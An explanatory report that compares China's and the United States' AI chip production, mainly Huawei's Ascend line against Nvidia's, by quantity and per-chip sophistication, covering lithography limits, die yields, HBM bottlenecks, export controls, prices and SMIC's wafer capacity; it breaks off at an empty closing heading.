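# China's AI chip shortfall against the United States, measured by quantity and by sophistication

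## Two gaps, and the parts of an AI chip that set them

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind machine learning, and companies that build and sell large AI models need hundreds of thousands of them. American companies design most of the world's supply. Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they produce fewer, and each chip can do less. The quantity gap is the ratio between the numbers of AI chips the two sides produce in a given period. The sophistication gap compares what a single chip from each side can do, expressed either as a ratio or as a lag in years.

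A simple identity ties the two together:

total computing power produced = number of chips × performance of each chip

It follows that the gap in total computing power is the quantity gap multiplied by the sophistication gap. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated both in September 2026 for the leading designer on each side: Huawei, the Chinese electronics company behind the Ascend line of AI chips, and Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the field. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, so Huawei makes roughly a quarter as many. Huawei's flagship of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two and arrive at roughly 25 times less computing power for Huawei. (A quarter of a seventh is a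 28th, but both fractions are rounded, and the full calculation takes in every model each company makes.)

Total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so closing one gap would leave the other unchanged. If Huawei had matched Nvidia's chip count in 2026, it would still have produced only about a seventh of Nvidia's computing power, and if it had matched Nvidia's performance per chip instead, it would have produced a quarter. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire uses the same calculation and calls the result the best single measure of a country's AI hardware output.

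### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A chip factory, or foundry, uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer layer by layer, a process called lithography. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Newer machines, which China cannot buy, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength draws finer lines.

Finer lines allow smaller transistors, the switches that do the computing, so more of them fit in the same area. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, by a length such as 7 nm or 3 nm, though the length no longer matches the size of any particular part. Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, are made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC on a process that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process that SMIC, China's leading foundry, runs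 in volume fits 113 million, according to Epoch AI. This roughly twofold difference in density is the most fundamental cause of the sophistication gap. Clock speed, power supply and the design of the arithmetic units account for much of the rest.

The finished wafer is then cut into pieces of silicon called dies. The die that does the computation is the logic die. Lithography machines cannot print one much larger than about 850 mm², and designers have reason to stay well below that limit because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply with area. If 70% of dies work in a phone chip of 137 mm², Epoch AI calculates that the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. This is probably why Huawei moved from two logic dies of about 665 mm² each in its previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, to two of about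 400 mm² each in the 950. The smaller dies give SMIC more working parts per wafer, which narrows the quantity gap, but they leave each finished chip with less silicon to compute with, which widens the sophistication gap.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the logic die with data. It is a stack of ordinary memory dies, of the type called DRAM, placed right beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries thousands of connections between them. The whole assembly is called the package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

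Here, "chip" always means the finished package. The industry sometimes also uses the word for the die, and counting dies instead of packages can double the total. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put Blackwell shipments up to October 2025 at 6 million, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies. The number of packages was 3 million.

A package needs all its parts, so the scarcest one limits how many chips a company can finish. For Huawei in 2026, that part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory also affects sophistication, because a fast logic die with slow memory sits idle much of the time, waiting for data.

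Different companies handle the main steps:

| Step | Nvidia's suppliers | Huawei's suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia itself | Huawei itself |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China), plus a stock of dies from TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC (China), plus foreign HBM from stock or smuggling |

In nearly all the available statistics, American production means the output of American chip designers, wherever the chips are made, which is mostly in Asia. Nvidia owns no foundries, and in its February 2026 annual report it describes a supply chain, from wafers and memory to packaging, that is concentrated mainly in Asia and is now expanding into the United States and Latin America. American output depends on access to Taiwan and South Korea.

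The Chinese column also includes foreign-made parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do on their own.

### Training and inference

To train a model, a computer system processes an enormous amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips working together for a long time, so each chip must be fast, and the chips must exchange results quickly.

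Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. In the first of its two stages, prefill, the chips process the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, they produce the answer piece by piece and must read the model's weights from memory at every step, so memory speed often matters more than the speed of the logic die. Huawei has built its 2026 range around this difference. The 950PR, for prefill, appears to use a cheaper and more plentiful kind of memory and moves 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, for decode, has the same logic dies but uses scarcer, faster memory that moves 4 terabytes a second.

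### The American export controls

The United States has restricted both what China can buy and what it can make, and these restrictions do not all affect the same gap.

Controls on advanced chipmaking tools came first, and McGuire traces these US and allied limits to the first Trump administration, which in 2020 also stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. This limits how sophisticated its chips can be, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade. The extra exposures also limit how many chips SMIC can make, because each one takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

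In October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further, restricting both advanced chips and the means of making them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced. The tool restrictions cover Chinese plants that make logic chips with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm and below, and plants that make DRAM at a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the circuit lines are spaced) of 18 nm or less. The department presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants. The rules affect both gaps, and the DRAM limit matters for AI chips because HBM is stacked DRAM.

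The chip restrictions barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. In October 2023 the department extended them to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the first limits, and in April 2025 it required licences for the weaker H20 as well. These restrictions limit the computing power Chinese companies can buy, but they don't directly affect how many chips those companies make or how good the chips are. Nvidia argues that its exclusion from the Chinese market has helped rivals there build up customers and software developers, which would in time narrow both gaps. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible, because a Chinese AI company that cannot get Nvidia chips has a strong reason to get Huawei's chips working.

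On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on HBM, including some made in foreign factories, and on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. The HBM rule would have achieved little if it had not covered foreign production, because two of the three big makers are South Korean. Of all the controls, the HBM control affects the quantity gap most directly, because a logic die needs memory to become a finished chip. It also affects the sophistication gap, because Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

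On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would relax the ban and allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip with over six times the processing power of the H20. Like the ban, the decision changes what China can buy without changing either production gap. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. By February 2026, however, Nvidia had a licence for only small quantities and had not yet earned any revenue from it.

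### Two companies as stand-ins for two countries

Most public comparisons are between Huawei and Nvidia, because each is its country's largest designer of AI chips and has published a roadmap with specifications for chips several years ahead. How well the two companies represent their countries depends on what one measures.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. Its share of the chips is much smaller. According to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, Chinese designers shipped 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the specialist Cambricon 116,000 each. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap,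 report finds* gives much the same order for the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28% of all AI chips shipped in the country, T-Head at 7%, Cambricon at 5% and Kunlunxin at 4%.

The two shares can both be right because the smaller designers' chips tend to be weaker. Cambricon is the best documented case. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, each with about 26% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip commonly used for comparison. Those sales come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 for Huawei's output that year. Cambricon sold about a seventh as many chips as Huawei but added only about a twentieth as much computing power.

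The main American omissions are Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google held almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own AI chips, called TPUs, at the end of 2025, around a fifth of the world's AI computing power. McGuire's rougher estimate, for 2025 production alone, is that if Google made 3 million TPUs, they had 34% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

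These omissions nearly cancel for total computing power. Including all Chinese designers multiplies Huawei's output by about 1.25, and adding Google multiplies Nvidia's by about 1.34, so the gap between the countries is about 7% wider than the gap between the companies. Including Amazon and AMD would widen it further. Huawei and Nvidia are less accurate stand-ins for their countries when quantity and sophistication are measured separately. Counting every Chinese designer roughly doubles the number of Chinese chips and, if Epoch AI's 80% figure is right, lowers their average performance by more than a third.

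Neither comparison measures the computing power a country has. That depends on its installed stock, which is all the chips its companies hold at a given date, whoever designed them, while production counts only the chips made in a year. China's stock includes many Nvidia chips, but the number is disputed. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, without saying which models, while Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia officially shipped no new ones there in that period. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and the computing power they rent abroad.

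## How to measure a chip's sophistication

The quantity gap is a ratio of two counts. The sophistication gap is harder to pin down, because a chip has several properties that matter to its users and Huawei trails Nvidia by a different amount on each. Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, and its figures range from parity to a gap of nearly seven times:

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Gap |
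|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density of the newest process (million per mm²) | 113 | 224 | 2 times |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic per dollar (billion operations a second) | 100 | 340 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

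The last two rows use an assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT. By September 2026 Huawei was asking nearly twice that, which changes both rows considerably.

### Transistor density

Transistor density describes a manufacturing process rather than a chip, so it doesn't account for the size of the die or the share of it used for arithmetic.

The twofold figure somewhat overstates the density gap between the two chips in the table, because its Nvidia number is for N3P, the TSMC process behind Rubin. The B300 is made on 4NP, an older, less dense process, so density explains less than a factor of two of its lead in arithmetic. Area explains about another factor of two, since the B300 has roughly 1,600 mm² of logic silicon and the 950DT has 800 mm². The rest comes from clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units.

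Published transistor densities are comparable only if they are based on the same mix of cells, because memory cells and the various kinds of logic cell pack at different densities. This matters when comparing Huawei's figure of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chips with Epoch AI's figure of 113 million for N+3, SMIC's best process.

### Why SMIC remains near 7 nm

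The finest repeating pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in a single exposure is k times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can gather, and k is a factor that can't physically go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. Ordinary EUV machines have a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nm. The finest wiring in a 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm, so EUV machines can print it in a single exposure but DUV machines can't.

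Chipmakers work around the DUV limit with multipatterning. In the simplest version, they split the pattern between two masks, each with every second line. They print and etch the first set of lines, coat the wafer again, and print the second set in the gaps. In another version, they print widely spaced lines, grow a thin film on both sides of each one, and then remove the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process doubles the number of lines again.

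Each pass takes machine time and has to line up with the one before, because lines that land a few nanometres out of place can ruin the circuit. Finer patterns need more passes and tolerate less misalignment. TSMC accepted these drawbacks for its first 7 nm process in 2018, then adopted EUV for later generations. SMIC can't adopt EUV, so it has kept refining DUV.

SMIC's N+2 process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's early 7 nm. Huawei used it for its 2023 phone processor and for the Ascend 910 dies that TSMC did not make. N+3 packs transistors more tightly and, like N+2, does not use EUV. TechInsights, a firm that dismantles chips to study them, found N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). The firm doubts that N+3 is viable for AI chips, because their much larger dies would have low yields on such a new process.

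Epoch AI nevertheless places the Ascend 950 on N+3. The two assessments are compatible if Huawei is willing to accept losses that would deter a company with a choice of foundries, and its move to smaller dies makes those losses easier to bear. Either way, this route offers little further gain, because Epoch AI expects SMIC's next node to increase density by only about 20%.

### Total processing performance

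Most comparisons start from arithmetic speed, and the US government has its own measure of it. The export controls of October 2022 multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bit length of each operation. Exporters objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and a year later the government replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

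TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI, consists of many such steps. The 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

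The speed on a chip's datasheet, usually given in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second), is equal to 2 × MacTOPS. Nvidia's H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

| Chip | Peak speed (TFLOPS) | Bit length | TPP | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 16 | 12,032 | 0.76 |
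| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

All four score well above 4,800, the level at which a data centre chip needs an export licence whatever its size. Nvidia's A100, the benchmark for the first controls, scores 4,992.

The B300 has 6.75 times the TPP of Huawei's new chip, the 950DT, but only 4.5 times that of the older 910C, so by this measure the new chip is a third weaker than the old one. McGuire takes the drop as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced AI chips in China, and that TSMC made most or even all of the 910 series. The die areas are consistent with that, since the 950DT has 40% less area than the 910C and slightly more TPP per square millimetre. This ratio, which the US rules call performance density, is about 9 for the 910C, 10 for the 950DT and 34 for the B300.

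TPP leaves out memory, the links between chips and the quality of the software. It also relies on the speed that the manufacturer advertises.

### Number formats

A chip can do the same calculation with numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the length usually doubles a chip's speed. They also cause larger rounding errors, so developers have to find out how short the numbers can be before a model gets noticeably worse. The usual floating-point formats, FP16, FP8 and FP4, are named after their bit lengths.

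A chip that does twice as many operations at half the bit length has the same TPP, but it may run models much faster. If a model works as well in FP8 as in FP16, an H100 can run it at 1,979 TFLOPS, twice its 16-bit speed. The Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8. If it has to use 16-bit arithmetic instead, it stays at 752 TFLOPS, and the H100 is 2.6 times as fast, although its TPP is only 1.3 times as high.

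The missing formats also complicate McGuire's point about Huawei's step backwards. The point holds for TPP, and almost certainly for 16-bit work. But on a model that runs well in FP4, the 950DT offers 2,000 TFLOPS, nearly three times what the 910C can do in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei designed the 950 series in large part for low-precision inference, so the new chip will be an improvement for many customers.

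Nvidia has gone further in the same direction. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the B300 at 2,500 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the bit length twice would normally raise that to 10,000, but the B300 reaches 13,500 in FP4. If the 950DT follows the normal pattern, it reaches about 500 TFLOPS at 16 bits. The B300 would then be five times as fast at 16 bits and 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits.

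The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) a chip counts as depends on which measure of performance is used. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's, except for the 910C, for which it compares FP16 speeds. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but 3.4 in total processing performance (TPP), so two sources may report different totals for the same number of chips.

Mixing number formats can also exaggerate progress. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the improvement in Nvidia's chips since the mid-2000s separately for each format. They note that Huang's law, a popular estimate of Nvidia's pace, compares older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4, and gives a rate of improvement nearly twice theirs.

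Formats of the same bit length can differ in accuracy, which speed figures do not reflect. Nvidia has its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and Huawei's next chip will support the company's own HiF8 and HiF4, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var*. A chip can also have more than one speed in the same format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists Nvidia's VR200, a Rubin chip, at 35,000 TFLOPS in NVFP4 for training and 50,000 for inference.

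### Memory bandwidth

A chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it must perform on each byte it fetches from memory to run at that speed. In FP4, this is about 1,690 for the B300 (13,500 ÷ 8) and 500 for the 950DT (2,000 ÷ 4).

These two numbers give the gap for any workload. If a program performs fewer than 500 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the B300 is twice as fast because it has twice the bandwidth. If the program performs more than 1,690, arithmetic limits both chips, and the B300 is 6.75 times as fast. Between these points, the gap grows steadily. At 1,000 operations per byte, the 950DT is already at its maximum of 2,000 TFLOPS, while the B300, still limited by bandwidth, reaches 8,000, making it four times as fast. Decode is usually towards the low end of this range, and prefill and training are towards the high end.

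Huawei's 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, almost the same as the H100's. The 950PR has half that, a fifth of the B300's bandwidth. Memory capacity also matters, because a model's weights have to fit in memory before the chips can use them. The B300 holds 288 gigabytes and the 950DT holds 144, although Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs Huawei ships in 2026 will have only 96.

The US government now considers a chip's memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, while its B300 is far over the TPP limit and somewhat over the bandwidth limit. Huawei's best chips, the 910C and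 the 950DT, would be under both limits.

### Performance per watt

Performance per watt shows how much computing a data centre can get from a fixed supply of electricity. Going by the speeds and power ratings that Blablová and Rahman list, the 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, the H100 1.4 trillion and the B300 2.1 trillion. The B300 is 3.3 times as fast as the 910C at 16 bits but draws 1,200 watts to the 910C's 700, so its performance per watt is just under twice as high. In FP4, a 4-bit format that the 910C lacks, the B300 performs about 11 trillion operations per joule.

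These figures cover only the chip. A working system also needs power for networking and cooling, and more of both if it uses more chips to do the same job.

The importance of a chip's energy efficiency depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. A Chinese company that can get plenty of power but few chips will care less about performance per watt than about performance per chip.

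### Performance per dollar

In 2022 Huawei could make up for slower chips with lower prices. Blablová and Rahman put that year's Ascend 910B at about $16,000 and Nvidia's H100 at $44,000. The 910B was a little over a third as fast, so a dollar bought about the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic from either company.

Epoch AI's comparison for 2026 prices Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000 and assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. Per dollar, the B300's advantage falls from 6.75 to 3.4 times for arithmetic and from two times to parity for bandwidth. Epoch AI cautions that the Huawei price has no authoritative source.

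News reports from September 2026 put the 950DT's price much higher than Epoch AI assumed. On 10 September, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised its indicated price to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), an increase of 20% to 50% in two months. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, cites a Bloomberg report that the price rose about 60% in three months to roughly the same level, on a par with Nvidia's B200. Bloomberg's figures imply a price of about $23,000 before the increase, so Epoch AI's assumption was about right for early summer but is now out of date.

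The same reports give new prices for Huawei's other chips. The 950PR, which cost between 50,000 and 70,000 yuan in March according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), had passed 80,000, and the 910C had gone from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. At the exchange rate Reuters used, they compare with a $40,000 B300 as follows:

| Chip | Price | B300's lead in TPP per dollar | B300's lead in bandwidth per dollar |
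|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 3.4 times | none |
| 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | 6.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 950PR, September 2026 | $11,900 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | 1.8 times | none |

For Huawei's flagship, the 950DT, the gap per dollar is now almost as wide as the gap per chip. It no longer matches US chips on bandwidth per dollar, though the older 910C still does. These comparisons use indicated prices, and actual prices vary with order size and extras such as networking equipment.

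US controls bar the sale of the B300 to companies in China, so they compare Chinese chips with each other or with smuggled ones. Huawei's prices therefore reflect scarcity as much as performance. Reuters' sources blame the price increase on high-bandwidth memory, which costs Chinese chipmakers several times what buyers elsewhere pay. According to *Huawei-Aktie*, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, still plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre project in Inner Mongolia.

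### Peak and delivered performance

All the speeds given so far are peak figures. No real program reaches them, because chips also spend time moving data and waiting for one another. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is called its utilization.

In the best-known test of a Huawei AI chip, DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of an H100, compared with the 76% expected from the two chips' datasheets.

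DeepSeek's 60% figure can be read in two ways. Blablová and Rahman apply it to the H100's peak, which gives 593 TFLOPS, and conclude that the 910C achieves about 80% of its own peak. But the H100 doesn't reach its peak either. In tests they cite by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, H100s achieved 700 to 750 TFLOPS on large matrix multiplications, or 71% to 76% of peak. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' measured performance, as one would expect of a test, the 910C achieved about 420 to 450 TFLOPS, or 56% to 60% of its peak. This second reading seems more natural, and it implies that the 910C delivers about a fifth less than it would if it reached the same share of its peak as the H100. DeepSeek's figure was for inference, however, so McGuire's use of it as evidence about training is less secure.

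Epoch AI attributes much of the gap between chips' specified and actual performance to software. Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch instead of programming the chip directly. The chipmaker's software then supplies routines, called kernels, that divide each calculation among thousands of arithmetic units and schedule data movement to keep those units busy. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. CUDA is more than a decade older and has far more users, whose demands have exposed its weaknesses and given Nvidia reason to fix them. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their CUDA programs to CANN.

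Software can affect a chip's performance as much as hardware does. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of the same Nvidia system under two inference programs. One produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per chip and the other 9,228, a nearly fivefold difference. Better software could also speed up Huawei's chips a great deal, without any manufacturing improvements from SMIC.

There is evidence that it has begun to. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. In 2026 it optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and demand for them surged, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*. The two episodes aren't directly comparable, because getting a finished model to run well is easier than training one.

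The 950 series also changes how programmers use the chip. Older Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time. The new ones can also run many separate threads that branch in different ways, as CUDA programs do. This should make Nvidia code easier to convert, but existing Ascend software has to be redesigned, which Tom's Hardware suggests may be slowing adoption. The 60% figure is for the 910C and can't simply be applied to a chip that works so differently.

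### Lag in years

A chip's lag is the time since the leader first sold a chip as good. Huawei's 950DT has about half the FP8 speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind.

The method can only place the lag within a range. The 950DT's TPP is between that of Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and H100, from 2022, so by that measure Huawei's 2026 chip is four to six years behind. Its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's but lower than that of Nvidia's B200, which reached 8 terabytes a second in 2024, so in bandwidth the lag is two to four years. The comparison must also use the same kind of date for every chip, because a chip's announcement, first deliveries and wide availability can be a year or more apart. Huawei, for example, expects Chinese developers to start training models on the 950DT only in 2027.

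A lag in years doesn't show how fast the leader is improving. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, four years of progress multiplies arithmetic speed by about seven and bandwidth by about 2.3, close to the B300's ratios over the 950DT of 6.75 and 2. If Nvidia's chips improved faster, both ratios could grow even if Huawei stayed exactly four years behind.

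## How to count the chips China makes

Huawei and SMIC don't publish how many AI chips they make, so every figure for China's output is an estimate. Some analysts estimate how many chips could be made from a factory's wafers. Others, such as IDC, count the chips that reach buyers. Their figures for the same year can differ severalfold, usually because they count different things.

### From wafers to chips

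The factory method multiplies a chain of factors:

AI chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield × share of capacity given to AI chips

The number of dies per wafer depends on their size. A modern wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 177 dies of 400 mm² if they could cover it completely. But rectangular dies don't fit a round edge, and engineers correct for the waste with an approximation:

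dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. For 400 mm² dies the result is 143.

"Dies per package" counts only logic dies. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one, while the 910C and the 950 have two. The packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. Epoch AI assumes 80% for Ascend chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, seems to have assumed about 75%. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS credited Huawei with enough dies for a million 910Cs but expected about 750,000 chips.

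The last factor, the share of capacity that goes to AI chips, is a business decision, because the same production lines also make phone processors and other chip designers want wafers.

### How yield falls with die area

A die works only if no serious defect lands on it. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the chance that a die escapes all of them is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Under this law, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. If 70% of dies work at one size, only 49% (70% of 70%) work at twice that size.

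The law links the two yields in Epoch AI's example, 70% for a phone processor of 137 mm² (Huawei's Kirin 9020) and 12% for a die of 800 mm². The larger die has 5.84 times the area, and 0.70 to the power of 5.84 is about 0.12. Both figures correspond to 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, one wafer gives:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
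| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

SMIC can therefore turn a wafer into about 320 phone processors or the logic dies for 25 Ascend 950s. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that this made phone processors better business and is why SMIC has devoted little of its advanced capacity to Ascend.

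The law probably underestimates the yield of large dies slightly. Real defects tend to cluster, and several on one die do no more harm than one. Designers can also switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a weaker product. The 70% starting point is an assumption, so the table is a guide to how yield changes with die size, not a measurement of SMIC's yields.

### What 20,000 wafers a month could make

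Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month for a large increase in Ascend production. If all of them carried 400 mm² dies, with the defect density from Epoch AI's example and two dies per chip, a year's output would be:

20,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 6 million chips

Packaging losses of 20% would leave 4.8 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but only 1.07 million of them are 950s with dies of this size, and the other 430,000 are older 910Cs.

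The calculation can also be run backwards, from chips to wafers. To finish 1.07 million 950s with a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei needs about 2.7 million working dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, that takes about 4,400 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC at the end of 2025. If only one die in ten worked, Huawei would need 15,600 wafers a month, still only about a third of that capacity.

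So a shortage of logic wafers can't by itself explain why Huawei makes so few chips, and both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues conclude that memory is the tighter limit. But SMIC's advanced capacity covers several processes, and it may have equipped only some of its lines for N+3, the newest process, which the 950 uses. TechInsights also expects N+3 yields on large dies to be low. Still, logic would be the limit only if SMIC had both a small N+3 line and a very poor yield.

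### SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and call these figures conservative. The CSIS report gives a similar figure for the end of 2025, a target of 50,000 wafers a month.

SMIC built this capacity with imported machines, despite the export controls. Patel and colleagues explain that the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from new rules because their own governments are supposed to issue matching rules. The matching rules often come six months later or not at all, and in the meantime Chinese chipmakers order years' worth of equipment. Some capable machines also remain legal to sell. The Dutch company ASML may still deliver its NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can print 7 nm chips, to certain SMIC plants.

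A factory's year-end capacity overstates what it can produce that year. New lines start up gradually, and Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip. Logic wafers also take months, so most of the capacity SMIC adds in the second half of 2026 will produce chips in 2027.

SMIC is also gaining a domestic competitor. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai with Huawei's help, and two of Reuters' sources expected it to process a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026). At the defect density used above, every thousand wafers a month would produce about 300,000 Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses. A new line will probably produce fewer working chips per wafer at first, and Reuters could not find out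 the line's yield.

Huawei's own factories are harder to assess. Patel and colleagues mention reports that the factories' combined output could overtake SMIC's in 2026. Tom's Hardware doubts that Huawei's factory is good enough to make data centre chips.

### Competition for wafers

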